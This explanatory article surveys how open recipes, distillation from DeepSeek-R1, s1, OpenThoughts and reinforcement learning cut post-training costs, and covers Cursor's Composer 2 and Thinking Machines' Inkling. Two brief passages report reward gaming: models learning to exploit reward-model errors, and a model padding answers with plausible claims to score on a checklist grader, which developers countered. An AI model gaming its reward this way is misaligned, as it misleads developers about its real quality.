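
Once a recipe is published, other teams can skip most of the search its developers paid for. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* reports that Ai2 reused its own Tülu 3 recipe, updated as Tülu 3.1, for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

A team that takes Olmo 3's base model, data and code can start with the final runs. Post-training 7B Think took 12,455 chip-hours, or about $25,000. The finished model scored 64.6 on AIME 2025, close to the 67.8 of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, but trailed it on MMLU, 77.8 to 85.4. The Olmo team attributes the knowledge gap mainly to Alibaba's distillation from its largest model.

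Two outside projects have used open recipes and models. At the company Pluralis, one researcher took a small Llama 3.2 base model through every stage of post-training on a single machine with eight A100 chips. Siri writes in *From Base to Reasoning Model* that this took "a matter of weeks". The article introduces the model as having 3 billion parameters, but its methods and results describe the 1-billion-parameter version.

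Siri does not give a cost. At the earlier rate of $1.50 per A100-hour, the machine would cost about $2,000 a week. Mid-training alone covered 140 billion tokens, which would take about 10 days at 40% of the chips' peak speed. Reinforcement learning took longer than the other three stages combined, so the total was probably at least $6,000.

The small model's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K rose from about 2% to 34% after mid-training, to 37% after fine-tuning and preference tuning, and to 72% after reinforcement learning. Some of the first jump may reflect learning to answer in the expected form, but the final near-doubling is harder to explain that way. The model showed no sign of broader expertise, ending at 27% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing among four options would score about 25%.

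Fine-tuning and preference tuning mainly helped the model follow instructions. After preference tuning, it met 61% of the checkable instructions in IFEval when answering without written reasoning, compared with 47% for Meta's Instruct version. Siri warns that the data may partly explain this result. The chips lacked the memory to hold the longest preference examples along with the frozen copy of the model, so the researcher removed those examples, leaving a larger share of short answers that closely followed a format.

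Almost everything else came from other groups. Meta had pretrained the model, Hugging Face supplied the main recipe and most of the training data, ByteDance supplied the reinforcement learning software, and an open collection supplied about 200,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The company also reported the result itself. The result supports the claim that one skilled person can apply a published recipe, but not that one person could have found the recipe.

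The other project, Confucius3-Math, came from NetEase Youdao, a Chinese education company that used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model for Chinese school mathematics. Training cost about $26,000, almost the same as post-training Olmo 3's 7B Think. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Confucius3-Math* that the model beat many much larger ones on mathematics benchmarks, especially those for Chinese schools.

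Wu and colleagues started with an existing reasoning model, which Alibaba had pretrained and DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. They chose it after 150-step trials of reinforcement learning on four candidates. They then used methods adapted from published work to train it in three stages, raising the maximum length from 4,000 to 8,000 and then 16,000 tokens.

Of the roughly 540,000 problems used in training, 330,000 came from the company's education business, and the other 210,000 were open. The team's researchers also had to fix new faults. The model began to mix languages in its answers, and in some runs repeated text spread from its reasoning to its answers until training collapsed. The $26,000 doesn't include the cost of collecting the company's problems or the researchers' work on these faults.

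### What stays expensive for a small team

Good training problems are costly because reinforcement learning needs tasks that are neither too easy nor impossible, and a reliable way to check the answers. For many of the programming tasks in Olmo 3, AI models rewrote the problem, wrote a solution and generated tests. The team kept a task only if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests. For the 7B model, it also removed problems the model solved in more than 62.5% of attempts. Other developers can reuse this material for mathematics and code, but a company in another field needs its own problems and checks.

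Models that carry out long tasks also need an environment to work in, such as a simulated website or a set of documents to search. Some of these environments may be getting cheaper to build. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, presents a 4-billion-parameter research assistant trained entirely in simulated search environments generated by a program. Searching documents is easier to simulate than many other kinds of work, so the method may not transfer to all of them.

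Evaluation took 10–20% of the compute while the Olmo team was developing the recipe on its 7-billion-parameter model. Reasoning models write long answers during tests too, and their scores vary from run to run. On GPQA, the typical standard deviation between repeated tests was about 1.5 points. A one-point gain from a new dataset could therefore be luck, and a small team that tests each version only once may choose the wrong one. For AIME, the Olmo team averaged its scores over 32 attempts at each problem.

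Skilled people may be harder to replace than computing power. *Olmo 3* lists more than 60 authors. Their engineering directly reduced the cost, as a later version of the software repeated the 7B Think reinforcement learning run in 6 days instead of 15, with similar results. Other teams can download that software, but they still need people who can run it and recognise when a run has gone wrong.

Coordination takes work too. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert recalls sending 40% more messages than anyone else at the institute to get post-training finished for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. He also says he never got another big post-training project going after Olmo 3. Ai2 has far more funding than most small teams. According to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million in 2025 to build open AI systems for science.

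Finally, running the finished model costs money. Interconnects' post on *Olmo 3* calls 32 billion parameters a popular size, partly because a model that size fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. Renting one H100 all year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500, more than thirteen times as much as the final DPO run. A reasoning model also takes longer to answer each question, so a service with many users needs more chips. NetEase Youdao limited this cost by choosing a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, with about 15 times the inference performance of DeepSeek-R1.

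## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and reasoning on a small budget

Olmo 3 and Confucius3-Math both built on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained mainly on long worked solutions from R1. These models were a harder test of the lesson from the 2023 Berkeley experiments.

### Rewarding correct answers

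*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two large models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards alone, without example answers. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active for each token. In each step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in areas such as mathematics, programming and logic. A program checked each result and also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because in long runs a language model learns to exploit their errors.

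The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against the others at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to about 3.9, so rare successes count for more. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. GRPO compares attempts within the group, so it doesn't need PPO's critic and uses less memory and computing.

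R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as it went back over its work. DeepSeek had not given it examples of this behaviour during reinforcement learning. But the base model's pretraining data already included a lot of written reasoning, and some of the web pages in it contained answers by OpenAI's models.

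R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand conversational examples at the start, a large round of supervised fine-tuning in the middle, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
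| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval (an AI judge's preference, corrected for length) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was nearly the opposite of Alpaca, in that it solved hard problems but the judge gave its answers low scores. The extra training stages more than tripled its AlpacaEval score and improved its programming, but its science score and one of its two mathematics scores fell.

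### Six students of one teacher

DeepSeek trained the smaller models on the same set of about 800,000 examples it used for the fine-tuning round in the middle of R1's training. For the 600,000 reasoning examples, an intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens.

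DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on this set for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. At the A100 rate used for the earlier cases, the computing would cost about $1,200–1,800 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $5,500–8,300 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
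| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but trailed it by 16 points on GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Its mathematics score is partly due to Alibaba's earlier training, because DeepSeek built the two smallest Qwen students on versions that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter student gives a cleaner comparison. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 26.7 on AIME, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA, so training on R1's answers added 46,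 10 and 13 points more than Alibaba's post-training did.

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, 91.6 on MATH-500 and 55.0 on GPQA. The distilled model, trained only on R1's outputs, scored higher on all three tests, by 25 points on AIME. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve DeepSeek's own early models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, because their answers grew longer but became repetitive. It worked better on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, which scored 22.3% on AIME compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, but this was less than half the score of the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

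For a developer with a small model and a small budget, training the model on a strong reasoning model's outputs was therefore cheaper and more effective than using reinforcement learning on it directly. DeepSeek added that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### Sky-T1, s1 and OpenThoughts

Academic groups also showed that much smaller sets of worked solutions could help. NovaSky, a team at Berkeley, published Sky-T1 shortly before R1 came out. According to its model description, the team used 17,000 answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, after checking that they were correct. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 19 hours on eight H100 chips. The announcement, NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025), put the price at $450.

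In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 training examples. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out reasoning and an answer for each. They then removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They chose the 1,000 from the remaining 24,496, drawing from 50 subject areas and favouring questions with long reasoning. Training the same Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 an hour.

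The team also made the finished model reason longer by blocking its stop signal when it was about to stop and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added word it reread the question and counted three. This raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7, or two more problems out of 30.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
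|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | – | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1, 32 billion | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1, 32 billion, with added "Wait" | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 |

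Small differences in this table mean little. NovaSky measured the starting model at 16.7 on AIME and 76.2 on MATH-500. Sky-T1's MATH-500 score is higher than NovaSky's figure for the starting model but slightly lower than the table's.

The choice of examples mattered for s1. Picking 1,000 at random, or picking the 1,000 longest, cut its AIME score by about 30% on average, while training on all 59,000 did not substantially improve it. Their correctness mattered less. An AI grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's.

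For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes a good set of reasoning examples, mostly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples at a time. Taking programming questions from the two best sources worked better than mixing 16. Asking the teacher model for 16 answers to each question was a good way to enlarge the set. Removing answers that looked wrong brought no significant benefit, in line with the s1 result. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on several tests.

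Their final model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored nearly as high on AIME as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. The project's earlier models scored 14.3 with 17,000 examples, 29.3 with 114,000 and 60.7 with about a million. The recipe also improved along the way, so the number of examples does not explain the whole rise, but a 7-billion-parameter model seems to need far more than the 1,000 examples that worked for s1. Guha and colleagues report a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA over DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, but they measured that model at 33.2, and using DeepSeek's published score of 49.1 reduces the lead to less than 5 points.

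### What the prices leave out

The $450 for Sky-T1 and the $14 for s1 each cover one successful training run. Alibaba had already pretrained the 32-billion-parameter model and taught it to follow instructions, and Alibaba and Google had paid to develop the teacher models. The s1 figure also excludes the cost of generating 59,000 solutions and grading two models' attempts at the questions. Neither figure includes the researchers' time.

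DeepSeek's own cost figure has the same gaps. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the training cost at $294,000, assuming $2 an hour for Nvidia's H800 chips: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1. This excludes pretraining the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would cost about $11 million at the A100 rate, though probably less on DeepSeek's newer chips. It also excludes preparatory experiments on a model with about 30 billion parameters, the failed runs on smaller models, and methods that DeepSeek tried and dropped, such as a reward model that graded each step of a solution.

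OpenThoughts illustrates how much experimentation can precede a single training run. If its 1,000 experiments used 31,600 examples each, they processed about 26 times as many examples as one pass over the final set of 1.2 million. Anyone who reuses the published data avoids paying for those experiments. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over the final set would cost roughly $900, assuming R1's average answer length.

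### Adding ability or drawing it out

Some researchers take the success of s1 as evidence that post-training only brings out what a model can already do. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), for example, concludes from it that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained parameters. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because s1 started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 84.0 on MATH-500, and some of that ability may have come from the instruction tuning rather than pretraining.

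Researchers usually test the idea with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The following table applies this formula to two invented problems, A and B.

| Model | Success per try, A | Success per try, B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
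| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

With one try, the trained model does far better because training has made it reliable on problem A. But it has lost the ability to solve problem B, even with 100 tries, while the base model solves both problems most of the time when given that many.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models, comparing them before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models passed them when *k*, the number of tries, reached the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version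 when each had 128 tries. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the problems it rarely solved. The base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K. It also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, made a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

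They got a different result for distillation. Training on R1's solutions let DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solve more problems than its base model at every value of *k* they tested. This comparison involved only one student and one teacher, but it is the most direct evidence that imitation can add ability.

Many of the runs that Yue and colleagues studied were small academic ones, and critics of their conclusion about reinforcement learning ask whether longer training would change the result. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied with ProRL, an experiment that trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed however many tries it had. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, pass@k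 still narrowed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side from Yue and colleagues in its title. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments gave some support to both sides.

An experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports the idea that post-training draws out ability a model already has. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to all of a model's parameters and tested the result, without further training. Such changes almost never helped small models, but the share that improved the score on a given task grew with model size, up to 32 billion parameters. Most of the improved models were better at one task and worse at others.

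Gan and Isola turned this into a method. They made, for example, 5,000 random versions of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a set of training problems, and let those 50 vote on each new answer. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO for the same training compute. Part of the advantage came from the voting, which takes 50 times as much compute per answer, and Gan and Isola attribute some of the gain to better formatting instead of better reasoning. Still, picking one version out of 5,000 takes only about 12 bits of information. A model can't learn much mathematics from so little, so most of the ability must have been in the pretrained parameters. This fits with Vergara-Browne and colleagues' finding that very short programs can bring out much of a model's performance.

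The trained models are more capable in the sense that matters to most users, whichever side is right about where the ability comes from. A person who asks a question once benefits from a higher pass@1. Hundreds of attempts are useful only when someone can tell which one is correct, as with code that has good tests. The dispute matters more to small developers, because if reinforcement learning mostly draws out ability the base model already has, its results will depend on that model. A developer who needs more will then have to find a stronger base model or a teacher model.

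### On-policy distillation

Fine-tuning on stored answers has a weakness. The student learns how to continue from the teacher's sentences, but once it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that the teacher's answers may never have covered. On-policy distillation, which Xiaomi uses to merge specialists, avoids this: the student writes the answers, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's at every token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the loss as an average over the tokens in the student's answers:

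L = average of KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher)

KL is the same measure of difference that appears in DPO's derivation. On-policy distillation provides a separate correction for each token of a 5,000-token solution, whereas reinforcement learning gives the whole solution one grade, which does not show where it went wrong.

The teacher only has to read the student's answer, which it can do in a single pass, as *Open-MOPD* (2026) explains. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes about 16 billion FLOP for the student to write, 64 billion for the teacher to read and 48 billion to train on, a total of 128 billion. Fine-tuning on stored answers takes only the 48 billion for training. For 100 million tokens at the A100 rate, that is about $43 compared with $16. The real gap is wider because chips work less efficiently when generating text. For tasks with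 many steps, the student also needs a live environment to act in, as *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* points out.

Access to the teacher is a bigger obstacle than cost. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and some versions need them for every token in the vocabulary. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the full vocabulary. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only its text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A developer therefore needs to use its own model or an open-weight model as the teacher. It can fine-tune on text from Gemini, as the s1 team did, but it cannot use Gemini for on-policy distillation unless Google cooperates.

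Distillation also works better when the teacher and student are alike. Wang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher for several students. On-policy distillation raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family from 46.3 to 56.0, but DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which reasons differently, improved only from 31.7 to 35.3. On-policy distillation improved the students quickly at first, but the gains soon stopped and sometimes reversed. Reinforcement learning improved them more slowly but for longer. A method that combines the two reached 59.0 with the Qwen3 student and 40.0 with DeepSeek's.

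Multi-teacher on-policy distillation merges specialist models by assigning each task to the teacher for its field. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five teachers, covering software engineering, general tool use, command-line use, web programming and general knowledge. The Beam developers used two, one for reasoning and long tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. They trained capability and much of what this field calls polish in separate models, then combined them.

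Each student answer needs only one teacher, so merging costs about the same as with a single teacher. The main expense is training the specialists, usually by reinforcement learning. The student can also forget skills that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that Nvidia handled this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as an additional teacher. Developers with less money may not need the on-policy method. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites experiments in which carefully tuned training on stored answers did equally well and averaging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains.

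### What a student can copy

The R1 students' results show that imitation can transfer more than style. The students gained tens of points on tests with fixed answers, and at least one could solve problems that its base model did not solve in many tries. But the Berkeley group's finding about ordinary chat answers still holds. Those answers give the student a conclusion, while R1's answers also include the steps, checks and changes of direction that led to it.

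Those habits are partly stylistic. Half of s1's training answers were wrong, so the student cannot have learned mainly correct facts from them. It learned to write out its reasoning at length and go back over it. For a model with enough knowledge, copying this form from the teacher leads to more correct answers.

The gains are uneven because careful checking helps a model find an error in a calculation but cannot supply a fact the model never learned. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the distilled Qwen models reach their MATH scores with less than a hundredth of the pretraining compute they would otherwise need, but the saving on GPQA is only several-fold. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed a few-fold across a broad range of tasks, and warns that distilled models often do worse on tests of factual recall.

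Copying also requires the teacher model's reasoning to be visible. Guha and colleagues trace the surge in small reasoning models to Gemini, QwQ and R1, whose full reasoning was visible to users. A company that hides this text, or shows only a summary, can sell its model's answers while withholding the reasoning, which is most useful for training a student model.

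## Cursor, Thinking Machines and the use of other firms' open models

s1 and OpenThoughts trained small research models on reasoning written by companies' models. By 2026, companies were building commercial products in similar ways. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, took an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot and trained it further. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, pretrained its own model but used Moonshot's to write some of its first fine-tuning data. Both firms had far more money than a university group but still relied on a model that Moonshot had paid to develop.

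### How Cursor's base model came to light

Cursor launched Composer 2, a programming model, in March 2026 without naming the base model in its launch post. A developer who posts on X as Fynn soon found an internal name in replies from Cursor's servers. The name contained "kimi-k2p5" and "rl", which pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and to reinforcement learning. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models.

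In a statement preserved by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation, and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models and rents out computing power for training them.

Later that month, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identified the base model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The team had chosen it after comparing candidates by their programming knowledge, their efficiency, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code and tracked a program's state.

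### Composer 2's training

Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset, most of it code, and then fine-tuned it briefly on programming tasks. To check that the extra pretraining was worthwhile, it gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward afterwards.

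During reinforcement learning, the model worked on programming tasks inside a copy of Cursor's product, with the same tools customers' sessions use. It made several attempts at each task, as in DeepSeek's GRPO, but Cursor left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all attempts at a task pass the tests, but half earn a reward of 1.00 and half earn 0.98 because of a small style penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 would give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had been right and half wrong. Without the division, the advantages are only ±0.01.

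The team did train for manner as well. It rewarded good coding style and clear communication and penalised, for example, creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. New faults appeared during training, such as long passages of reasoning written into the comments of the code, and the team added rewards to correct them. It also charged the model for effort:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

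Here *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns used in an attempt, and the constants *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first three units of effort add 2.0 to the penalty, while three more units after the 99th add only 0.3. The model therefore learns to answer easy requests quickly without giving up on long ones.

Composer 2 also provides evidence on the disputed question of whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Yue and colleagues had found that it improved results when models had one try at a problem, but not when they had many. On a held-out set of Cursor's tasks, both Composer 2's average score and its best score in several attempts rose throughout training. This isn't conclusive, because Cursor tested its own model on its own kind of task, but its training run was far larger than most of those Yue and colleagues studied.

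### Cursor's share of the compute

Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said about a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% for Composer 2.5, which was released in May 2026 and built from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint.

Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* page lists about 15 trillion more for K2.5. Training the base model therefore took roughly 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

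| Model | Share of compute in the base | Cursor's own training, FLOP | Cost at the A100 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 25% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | $59 million |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $111 million |

These figures could be well off. Robinson's figure of a quarter was approximate, and the estimate leaves out Moonshot's post-training. Cursor's newer chips also do more arithmetic per dollar than an A100, although reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Even if the true costs were a third as high, Cursor would have spent several times the $2.6 million that Xiaomi reports for reinforcement learning on MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The shares also matter legally, because the European Union can treat a company that modifies a model heavily enough as the provider of a new one.

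### Composer against closed models

The table gives the scores Cursor measured, with the developers' own figures in brackets where Cursor lists them. Claude Opus 4.6's first Terminal-Bench score comes from that benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
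| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, on CursorBench and 11–14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored almost 9 points higher than Kimi K2.5 did when Cursor tested it, but less than 1 point higher than Kimi K2.5 did in Moonshot's measurement. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures are right, Composer 2 trailed both closed models on both public tests.

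CursorBench was the most favourable test for Composer 2, since Cursor took the tasks from its own engineers' work and ran them in the software the model had trained in. But it may be closer to what customers need. A typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7–10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the request is much shorter and vaguer. The tasks are also private, so other developers cannot have trained on them.

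Composer 2.5 also did well in outside tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents and first on a hard set of software problems, with the second-lowest cost per task. The standard version cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A company specialising in one field could therefore compete with frontier labs' general models, at least in that field and for a time.

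### Inkling and its first examples

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and the company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the usual formula, this pretraining takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $37 million at the A100 rate.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Inkling as an example of an American company learning from a Chinese model. The claim is correct. Thinking Machines says in its announcement that it began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on data generated by "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". The company's formal disclosure, *Training Data Documentation*, mentions only that the company generates and uses synthetic data.

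Thinking Machines adds that this first round took a small fraction of the compute and that most of the compute went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. But compute is a poor measure of what a model learns from its examples. In the s1 paper, training on 1,000 examples for about 7 chip-hours changed how a model reasoned. The announcement doesn't compare Inkling with a version trained without Kimi's data, so the size of Kimi's contribution is unknown.

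| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7 | 29.4 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.2 | 87.9 | 92.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 77.6 | 76.8 | 95.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8 | 51.3 | 84.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9 | 36.9 | 68.3 |
| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 79.8 | 70.2 | 63.5 |

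Inkling was about level with Kimi K2.5 on the first three tests and ahead on the others. It beat Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest closed models, at following checkable instructions, but trailed it by more than 15 points on four of the other five tests. Thinking Machines wrote that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and recommended it as a base for others to adapt.

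The company also tried to stop Inkling from earning reward through polish alone. One automatic grader compared each long answer with a checklist of what it should contain. A model can score well on this by listing many plausible facts, so a second grader searched the web to check each claim and penalised those that failed.

### Tinker: post-training as a service

Thinking Machines lets customers fine-tune its models through Tinker, a service it launched in 2025. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), the customer writes a short Python program that supplies the data and defines what counts as a good answer, while Tinker assigns the chips, runs the training and saves the results. To switch to another open-weight model, the customer changes one line of code. Fireworks AI has since offered a compatible service that trains all of Kimi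 K2.5's parameters by reinforcement learning, so other firms can rent much of the training infrastructure that Cursor used.

In November 2026, Thinking Machines had its next model, Inkling 2 Small, fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. Inkling 2 Small wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and fixed errors without help. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the job cost $426 and took 4 hours and 17 minutes. Alpaca cost about as much in 2023, but a team of researchers had to do the work. Thinking Machines measured the tuned model's prediction error on new data at about 15% below the base model's, but this doesn't show how much more useful the model became.

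Inkling 2 Small is also much stronger than its predecessor, Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the improvement to more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement learning run that included hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it a score of 31 on an index of many tests, up from 13 for Inkling-Small and level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Per task, it used about four times as many tokens as Inkling-Small and cost almost six times as much.

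### Amazon's Ergo

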